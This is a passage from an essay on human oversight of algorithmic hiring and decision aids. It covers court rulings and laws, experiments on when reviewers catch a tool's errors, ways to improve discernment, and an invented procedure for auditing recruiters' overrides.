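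In July 2024 the judge let the case continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because Mobley had alleged that the software itself recommended some applicants and rejected others. In May 2025 she allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates. But if the theory succeeds, suppliers will not be able to avoid liability just by leaving the final decision to a customer.

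Britain has relaxed its version of Article 22. Since February 2026, organisations have been able to make most kinds of important decision by software alone, unless the decision uses sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for human intervention. The new act does not define "meaningful" human involvement, but anyone judging whether a decision had it must consider how far profiling produced the decision. British employers now have less reason to add a reviewer who only clicks "confirm", because full automation is often lawful if applicants can object afterwards.

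### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and found that they rely on people to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which people mostly can't do. As a result, the policies make faulty tools look acceptable. An agency can answer criticism of its algorithm by pointing to the human reviewer, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame that person.

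*State v. Loomis* (2016) illustrates the second problem. Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a commercial risk score at sentencing, although its maker kept the formula secret. The court reasoned partly that judges were free to disagree with the score, but it had no evidence that they could tell when they should.

Green proposes that agencies first justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review and approve the plan before the agency could go ahead. Agencies would also track overrides afterwards.

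Several experiments support Green's first claim. People who saw severely biased hiring advice mostly chose the candidates it favoured, and Dell'Acqua's recruiters missed many of their AI's errors. But the claim is too strong as a general rule. The child protection workers in Allegheny County were less likely to follow wrong scores than correct ones, and the teams in the later trial protected children better with a score than without one.

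The mixed evidence supports his proposal, though. Reviewers succeed in some workplaces and fail in others, so an agency can't know whether its own reviewers will succeed without testing them. If reviewers always failed, a government could abandon human oversight. A private employer has no electorate to approve its plans, but it could run the same test.

His proposal is weaker on what the test should compare. An agency that can't prove its reviewers catch errors might keep a purely human process that makes even more mistakes, because nobody has asked for proof that the human process works. In the first section's example, the recruiter using her aid did no better than the aid alone, but without it she would have made six fewer correct decisions. A fair trial would compare people alone, people with the tool, and the tool alone. It would also need to be repeated, because Virginia's judges seemed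 to use their risk scores less over time.

### Bad reviewers or bad conditions?

Defenders of oversight can reply that its failures come from reviewers' working conditions. Many reviewers have too little time, see only a score or have a manager who dislikes disagreement. This reply has some merit, since the bail judges and the participants who copied a biased AI all had to decide quickly.

The radiologists, however, had no time limit, and the AI still did not make them more accurate on average. Reviewers don't learn how far the AI's opinion overlaps with their own just by having more time. Article 26 requires reviewers to have competence, training, authority and support. These would remove some causes of failure, but an employer could provide all four and still have reviewers who don't improve decisions.

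Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) argue instead, in *Better together? Human oversight as means to achieve fairness in the European AI Act governance*, that catching errors is only one purpose of oversight. Oversight also keeps a person answerable for the decision, since software can't be sued or punished, and it leaves room for empathy. They describe a teacher who talks to a failing student, learns that he is struggling with an undiagnosed illness or caring for siblings, and gives him more time. Many people would also find it undignified to have their future decided without any human attention.

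A reviewer can serve these purposes without being more accurate than the software, so experiments on accuracy can't refute them. But whether she serves them depends on what she is able to do. A recruiter who approves 300 rejections a day from scores alone has no chance to show empathy. Naming her as the responsible person gives the employer someone to blame, as in Elish's moral crumple zone, but doesn't protect applicants. Corrêa and colleagues conclude that the AI Act only partly serves these purposes. The gaps they identify include its division of duties between supplier and employer and its lack of rules on how organisations should arrange oversight.

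The right to contest a decision seems to me the best-founded part of these laws.

A recruiter who hears an objection learns something the software lacked, such as a dropped connection, while one who routinely confirms every rejection just sees the same score again. None of the experiments described so far tested reviewers who were responding to an objection, so their poor results are weak evidence about how well appeals work. But appeals help only people who know that something went wrong and are able to complain.

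### What a regulator could measure

A regulator applying the SCHUFA test could start with how often recruiters reject applicants with low scores. It could then have the employer hide the score for a random sample of files, to see how often recruiters reject low scorers without it. Suppose recruiters at two firms reject 95 percent of low scorers when they see the score. When they don't see it, recruiters at the first firm reject 90 percent and those at the second reject 60 percent. Seeing the score therefore raises the rejection rate by 5 percentage points at the first firm and 35 at the second. A court might still treat the two firms alike, since the judges in the SCHUFA case looked at how often a low score led to refusal.

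The regulator could test whether reviewers catch errors by adding faulty recommendations to old applications, so that no real applicant loses a job. For example, a file might contain another person's score, or a log showing that the test had crashed. The regulator would know which files were faulty, so it could judge the reviewers without knowing how any applicant would have performed at work.

Suppose there are 200 files, and 20 of the recommendations are wrong.

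| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 6 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Correct recommendations overridden | 18 of 180 | 9 of 180 |
| Total overrides | 24 | 24 |
| Wrong final decisions | 14 + 18 = 32 | 5 + 9 = 14 |

Following every recommendation would have produced 20 wrong decisions. Reviewer A's overrides increase that number and Reviewer B's reduce it, but a regulator couldn't tell this from their override totals, which are equal. A regulator that counted only the errors each reviewer caught would notice that A is weak, but not that she does more harm than good.

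The test has limits, because reviewers may be more careful if they know about it and planted faults may be easier to spot than real ones. If an applicant's test crashed, there is a trace in the file, whereas a slight bias against older applicants shows up only across many decisions. To detect that bias, the regulator would need to compare rejection rates between groups, in both the software's recommendations and the final decisions, and see whether reviewers reduce the gap or widen it.

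The useful figures on appeals are how many rejected applicants object, how long they wait and how many succeed. A firm with almost no appeals may have an excellent tool, or its applicants may not know that they can object. The regulator could tell which by reviewing a random sample of uncontested rejections.

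## What can institutions do to get reliance right?

An employer can plant faulty recommendations among old files and find that its recruiters miss most of a tool's mistakes, but it won't learn from this how to help them. It could explain the scores, show recruiters their past results, make them decide before they see the advice, train them, or limit their overrides. All of these can change how often people follow a tool. The harder test is whether they improve *discernment*, the gap between how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice.

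### Why less aversion is not enough

*Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) combined 89 results from 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion. On average, the measures reduced it by 0.23 standard deviations, a small effect. Measures that changed the setting in which people used the algorithm reduced it most, by 0.55. The researchers recommend further tests of two of these measures, telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and describing the task in more objective terms.

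A recruiter cannot tell from either of these whether a particular score is right. Suppose she disagrees with a decision aid about 30 applicants and defers to it half the time, whether or not it is right. Her employer then tells her that most of her colleagues find the aid useful, and she starts deferring 80 percent of the time. The table shows how many of the 30 decisions she gets right.

| | A good aid (right in 20 of the 30) | A poor aid (right in 10 of the 30) |
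|---|---|---|
| She gives way half the time | 10 + 5 = 15 | 5 + 10 = 15 |
| She gives way 80 percent of the time | 16 + 2 = 18 | 8 + 4 = 12 |

The same message leads her to make three more correct decisions with the good aid and three fewer with the poor one. Her discernment is zero in both cases, because she follows right and wrong advice equally often. An employer that knows its aid is good can still benefit from such a message, but it would do better to let the aid settle all 30 disputes, which would give 20 correct decisions. Similarly, letting people adjust a model's forecasts gets more people to use a good model, but it doesn't show that they adjust the right forecasts.

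### Explanations that people can check

Many designers hope that people will notice a wrong recommendation if they can see the reasons for it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested when this works. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time, while people working alone in pilot studies were right 83.5 percent of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, and others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

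The first experiment had 340 participants. In small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no detectable difference to how often people accepted a wrong suggestion. In the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong suggestions. They also chose the correct exit more often overall, so they were not just rejecting more advice, right or wrong. The researchers had not planned that second analysis.

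Vasconcelos and colleagues explain the results by suggesting that people check an AI's answer when checking seems worth the effort. Dell'Acqua gave a similar explanation for why recruiters stopped checking a better AI. A highlighted route saves little work in a small maze, which anyone can solve quickly, but in a huge maze tracing the route is far easier than solving the maze. Two further experiments changed how hard the explanation was to use. When the AI described its route as a list of moves, such as "left, up, right", people accepted more wrong suggestions than with the highlighted route, and about as many as with no explanation. When the highlighted line turned blue after crossing a wall, people accepted no wrong suggestions. Only 15 people used that version, and each saw about three wrong suggestions, so the true rate is probably not exactly zero.

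Raising the reward for a correct answer helped too. In an experiment with 114 people, participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they earned 50 cents instead of one cent for each maze they answered correctly.

The maze task suits explanations unusually well, because anyone can see when a line crosses a wall. Explanations of hiring scores rarely expose an error so clearly. If a tool reports that the applicant's 41 is mostly due to a low reasoning score, the recruiter learns where the number came from, but not whether the reasoning test measured him properly. A note next to the score saying that his connection dropped after 15 minutes would be much more useful to her in judging it. This is an inference from the maze task, and it applies only to faults that leave a record. In Schemmer and colleagues' hotel review experiment, where highlighted words could not clearly show that the advice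 was wrong, people switched more often to right advice and slightly more often to wrong advice.

An explanation can also give people false confidence in their own corrections. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment at a large fashion company. Brown identifies the company as Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade, in the MIT Sloan article *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*. Tapestry's employees decide how many of each product to send to each shop. For half of the decisions, they received advice based on a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales, which is a simple formula. For the other half, the advice came from a hard-to-interpret machine learning model that used 16 weeks of sales, along with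 promotions and holidays.

When employees felt very uncertain about demand, they accepted the opaque model's advice more often than the simple formula's and made better decisions with it, although the two algorithms performed about equally well. Overruling the simple formula led to more empty shelves and lower sales. In interviews, employees described coming up with stories about why the formula had produced an odd number and then "correcting" it. DeStefano and colleagues call this overconfident troubleshooting.

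The experiment doesn't prove that opacity itself helped. The employees also knew that respected colleagues had helped to develop and test the opaque model, and Brown reports that the researchers attribute its acceptance to both the opacity and the colleagues' involvement. A simple formula with the same backing might have done just as well. The employees' decisions improved because they accepted more advice that happened to be good, and if the opaque model had developed a fault, they probably would not have noticed. An employer that hides how a score works also makes it harder for applicants to contest it.

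Some tools show a confidence level with their predictions, but people don't necessarily use it well. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, and the intermediate ones made them less accurate. An employer might do better to withhold intermediate scores.

### Feedback on results

People need to know how good a tool is, and how good they are, before they can decide when to trust it. In every version of an online experiment on risk assessments, Green and Yiling Chen found that participants could not judge their own accuracy or the tool's, and did not adjust their reliance on the tool to match its performance. Whether feedback helps depends on what it contains.

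Zara, the Spanish fashion chain, has a tool that recommends price cuts for its end-of-season sales, but a manager for each country makes the decision. In a 2008 trial, the tool raised revenue by almost 6 percent. But when Zara introduced it widely in 2010, managers often ignored it. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) found that managers kept cutting prices out of habit to clear stock, although the company wanted to maximise revenue.

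In 2011, Zara began to show each manager a revenue score from 0 to 100 for every group of products. This had no significant effect on how often managers followed the tool's recommendations. In 2012, it added the manager's own score from the same week of the previous year. Managers in franchise countries had been following 46.4 percent of recommendations, and this share then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to managers in countries where Zara owned the shops. The score apparently meant little to managers until they could compare it with the previous year's.

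This was not a randomised test, because Zara made both changes everywhere at once and the managers in the comparison group had helped to design the tool's screen. The rate rose most, by 15 points, among the franchise managers who had followed the tool least, and fell by about 5 points among those who had followed it most. The researchers see this as the least compliant managers catching up. Some of it may be a statistical effect, because people with an unusually high or low rate in one period tend to be closer to average in the next, but that can't explain why the overall average rose.

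Zara's revenue scores also improved over these years, but the study doesn't isolate how much of that came from the new display. Managers could see from the feedback that their season was going better than the last one, but not whether their overrides had helped. The display moved them towards a tool that was probably better than their old habit, but the study doesn't show whether they got better at spotting the tool's mistakes.

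Feedback meant to improve discernment would group overrides by the reason for them. Suppose a recruiter hired 15 people against the advice, ten because she liked them and five because of a fault in the test. Her employer could tell her that seven of the ten had left within three months, compared with one of the five. None of the experiments described here has tried this.

### Thinking before seeing the advice

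An employer could also make it harder to accept advice without thinking. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested several ways to do this, which they call cognitive forcing functions, such as making people wait before they could see the AI's explanation. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, these measures led people to accept both wrong and right advice less often. If so, they mostly made people rely on the AI less.

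Participants performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. An employer that asks its recruiters to choose between two versions of a tool could therefore end up with the one that leads to worse decisions. Recruiters who dislike a forced delay might also spend it on other work, such as email.

A stronger version of the same idea is to have recruiters record their own decision before they see the score. This should keep them from anchoring on the score, though none of the hiring experiments has tested it. They might instead anchor on their own decision, as participants in the hotel review study may have done.

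Deciding before seeing the score also gives the employer a record of what each recruiter would have done alone, a more certain benefit than protection from the score's influence. If a first judgement takes two extra minutes, 300 files take ten extra hours. An employer that wants the record more than the protection could hide the score at first in a random tenth of the files, which would add one hour.

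### Warnings and training

Simply warning people has a poor record, both in Skitka's flight task and among the European professionals.

Practice with a faulty tool seems more promising, because people experience the mistakes themselves. Before the real task in the maze experiments, everyone solved practice mazes with the AI, learned after each one whether their answer was right, and saw the AI make mistakes. They still accepted more wrong suggestions in medium mazes than in small ones when they had no explanation to help them. Because everyone had the practice, we can't tell from these experiments how much it helped, but it did not make people check when checking was hard work.

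Employers use implicit association tests in training on unconscious bias. In the résumé-screening experiment, Wilson and colleagues had half of the participants take a test of this kind before they screened candidates and the other half take it afterwards. The test takes about five minutes. People sort names or pictures and words about status as quickly as they can, and differences in their speed indicate which racial groups they associate with high status.

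Participants who took the test first chose Black and Hispanic candidates for well-paid jobs about 13 percent more often than those who took it afterwards. For badly paid jobs, they chose Asian candidates about 13 percent less often. All of these differences went against the usual stereotypes. The order of the tasks had a statistically significant effect on how differently people treated the two kinds of job, but none of the individual comparisons was significant, so the 13 percent differences are best read as a trend.

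Even if the effect is real, the test seems to have changed which candidates people preferred in general. The analysis found no sign that it changed how they responded to the AI's recommendations, so the effect isn't evidence that they got better at telling good recommendations from bad ones. The candidates were about equally qualified, so choosing more members of one group was not more accurate, although it could offset a bias in the other direction. Participants may also have guessed from a test about race what the researchers were looking for. They screened the résumés in the same session as the test, whereas a recruiter might still be reading applications months after taking it.

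### Advice designed around the person

All of these measures try to change the recruiter, but McLaughlin and Spiess changed the advice, in an online experiment with 1,083 people and 25 imaginary applicants. Participants knew which role an applicant wanted (engineering, sales or communications), while the algorithm's only input was the applicant's personality type, from A to E. All the engineering applicants were good, as were 60 percent of the sales applicants and 40 percent of the communications applicants. A perfectly logical person who knew only the role would have made 76 percent of decisions correctly, as would an algorithm given only the personality type.

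Designers usually build an aid to recommend whatever is most often right, which here meant hiring every type except A. Most type E applicants were good, but only because the group included engineers, and participants did not need help with engineers. Most type E applicants in sales and communications were bad. The researchers therefore built a second algorithm that ignored the engineers and recommended rejecting type E as well, which they call complementary advice. Two other versions made no recommendation for types B and C, for which the algorithm's information was less useful.

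| Advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| Usual advice | 76.2% |
| Usual advice, silent on types B and C | 78.8% |
| Complementary advice | 81.6% |
| Complementary advice, silent on types B and C | 80.1% |

Participants did no better than the algorithm alone when they received the usual advice, but outperformed it by more than five points when they received complementary advice. This is the clearest example here of a measure that improved discernment. Participants followed the advice about sales and communications and mostly overrode it for engineers, as the designers had hoped. The last version, with only one mistake in 25, should in theory have been the best, but it did not beat the simpler complementary advice, perhaps because it was harder to follow.

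The complementary algorithm would have been less accurate than the usual one if used alone. It recommended rejecting engineers with type E, all of whom were good, and the design depended on the human to overrule those recommendations. That is risky if recruiters are tired or have 300 files to read. The experiment also favoured the design, because participants could see a chart of all the applicants and an explanation of the algorithm. Even so, 376 of the 961 people who received advice answered at least one question about their algorithm wrongly, and the benefits in that group were mostly too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

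Before using complementary advice in hiring, an employer would have to find out what its recruiters know that the tool doesn't, and how they respond to advice. It can't learn this from records of who was hired and how they performed, so complementary advice is still only a promising idea for hiring. No real employer in these studies has tried it.

It may be easier to withhold the tool's advice when it would add little. McLaughlin and Spiess cite research by Noti and Chen (2023), in which people relied more on advice when they received it only some of the time, and became more accurate when the researchers chose those times well. Agarwal and colleagues also calculated that most X-rays are better given either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who has not seen its estimate. Similarly, a recruiter could receive scores only for applicants well above or well below the cut-off and judge the rest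 herself. Whether this would help depends on how well she judges borderline applicants, which the employer would have to measure.

### Rules about overrides

Employers can also regulate overrides directly, for example by capping how often a recruiter may depart from the tool, but the evidence is thinnest here. In the first section's example, the recruiter overrode the tool 12 times, was right in six of those cases, and made 78 correct decisions out of 100. If a cap of eight makes her drop four overrides at random, she will be right in about four of the remaining eight, and the total will stay at about 78. If the cap instead leads her to override only in the eight disputes where she knows a concrete fact, including at least one where she used to give way, and she is right in seven of them, the total rises to 84. So the cap helps only if it makes her choose more carefully. A cap of four would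 block half of those eight informed overrides.

Limiting the size of overrides has equally uncertain effects. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite one study in which only small departures from a recommendation helped, and another in which only large ones did. In the hiring data from 15 firms, choosing a red applicant was worse than choosing a yellow one, which supports a stricter rule for larger departures in jobs like those.

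Having to write down a reason should make a recruiter notice whether she has a fact or only an impression. The employer should also ask for reasons in a random sample of the cases where she followed the tool's advice, so that following it isn't easier than overriding it, as it was under Kentucky's rule. Reasons also help the people who maintain the tool. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention several studies in which companies improved an algorithm after learning why its users had departed from it. If 30 recruiters report dropped connections in one month, the employer should repair the test as well as approving the overrides.

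A second reviewer could catch careless overrides, but she could also copy the first reviewer or the score. To get an independent opinion, the employer would have to hide the first reviewer's decision and the score from her until she had made her own decision. Using a second reviewer only in disputes where the first gives no checkable fact would save time. These suggestions are guesses, since none of the studies here compares different kinds of second review.

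Companies have gone further by running experiments to test whether overrides improve results. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (2020), Kesavan and Kushwaha studied a car parts retailer that experimented with its merchants' freedom to overrule a data-driven tool. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite this work among studies linking departures from recommendations to worse results. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues used two field experiments at Zalando, a large European online retailer, to measure how managers' overrides of its pricing algorithms affect the business. Such experiments are better than a simple audit because managers choose when to override. If the products they reprice sell badly, the managers may have been wrong, or they may have chosen products that were already selling poorly.

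A retailer sees the sales of every product, whatever price it sets, but an employer that wants to audit its overrides must find another way to learn about the people it turned away.

### A procedure for one employer

Suppose a call centre has 1,800 applicants and wants to know how much freedom to give its recruiters. It first defines success, for example as a new worker staying at least six months and handling calls well enough. It then randomly divides the applicants into three groups of 600 and fills 100 jobs from each. The results below are invented.

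| Who chose | Hired | Successful after six months |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters without the score | 100 | 58 |
| The score alone | 100 | 66 |
| Recruiters with the score | 100 | 64 |

Recruiters seem to do better with the score than without it, but no better than the score alone. But with 100 people in each group, even the difference between 58 and 66 could easily be due to chance. The employer would need almost 400 hires per group to have a good chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 50 and 60 percent. A small firm would have to collect results over several years or combine them with those of other firms that use the same test.

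In the third group, recruiters record the grounds for every decision before anyone knows how it turned out.

| Grounds for hiring | Hired | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| The aid recommended it | 76 | 50 |
| Against the advice, because of a checkable fact | 10 | 8 |
| Against the advice, because of an impression | 14 | 6 |

Next, the employer needs to learn about the applicants in this group whom the recruiters rejected. The aid had recommended 60 of these 500 people and advised against the other 440. In addition to its normal hires, the employer offers jobs to 20 of the 60 and 40 of the 440, chosen by lot. Suppose everyone accepts, and 13 of the 20 and 12 of the 40 succeed.

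Thirteen of the 20 succeeded (65 percent), almost the same rate as the 66 percent among people the recruiters had hired on the aid's advice. The recruiters gained nothing by turning those 60 people down. Twelve of the 40 succeeded (30 percent), so the aid and the recruiters were mostly right about the applicants they both rejected. With so few people, the true rate for this second group could be anywhere from about 16 to 44 percent.

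An employer can also use the lottery to estimate how the score would have done alone. The aid recommended 136 people in this group, and if about 65 percent of them would succeed, hiring 100 of them at random would produce about 65 good workers. This estimate matters where the law restricts fully automated rejections and an employer can't let the score decide for a whole group.

Hiring people whom everyone advised against is expensive. Of those 40 people, 28 fail, so if each failure costs $5,000, this part of the lottery costs $140,000. The employer could spend less by inviting the sampled applicants to an interview or a day of trial work instead, but would then learn only how they perform there. Employers should not use a hiring lottery for jobs where a bad hire could injure someone.

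Based on the log, the employer should probably allow overrides that rest on a checkable fact and end those that rest on an impression. If the 14 people hired on an impression had been ordinary recommended applicants, about nine would have succeeded instead of six, bringing the group's total successes to 67. That calculation rests on only 24 overrides, so the employer should give the new rule to a random half of its recruiters and compare them with the rest. It should be even more careful about ranking individual recruiters, who may have made only two or three overrides each.

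No study here has tested the whole procedure, and its parts have very different support.

| Step | Tested or inferred |
|---|---|
| Compare people with and without the tool on randomly chosen cases | Tested as a method, in Grimon and Mills's trial in child protection |
| Let the tool override some rejections at random | Tested in Cowgill's experiment, for interviews |
| Record the grounds for each decision | Inferred; its effect on decisions is unknown |
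| Hire a random sample of rejected applicants | Inferred from Cowgill's experiment |
| Allow or forbid overrides according to their grounds | Inferred from the evidence on private information |

The employer would also have to repeat the comparison from time to time, because a test that predicts success in one labour market may do worse when different people apply.
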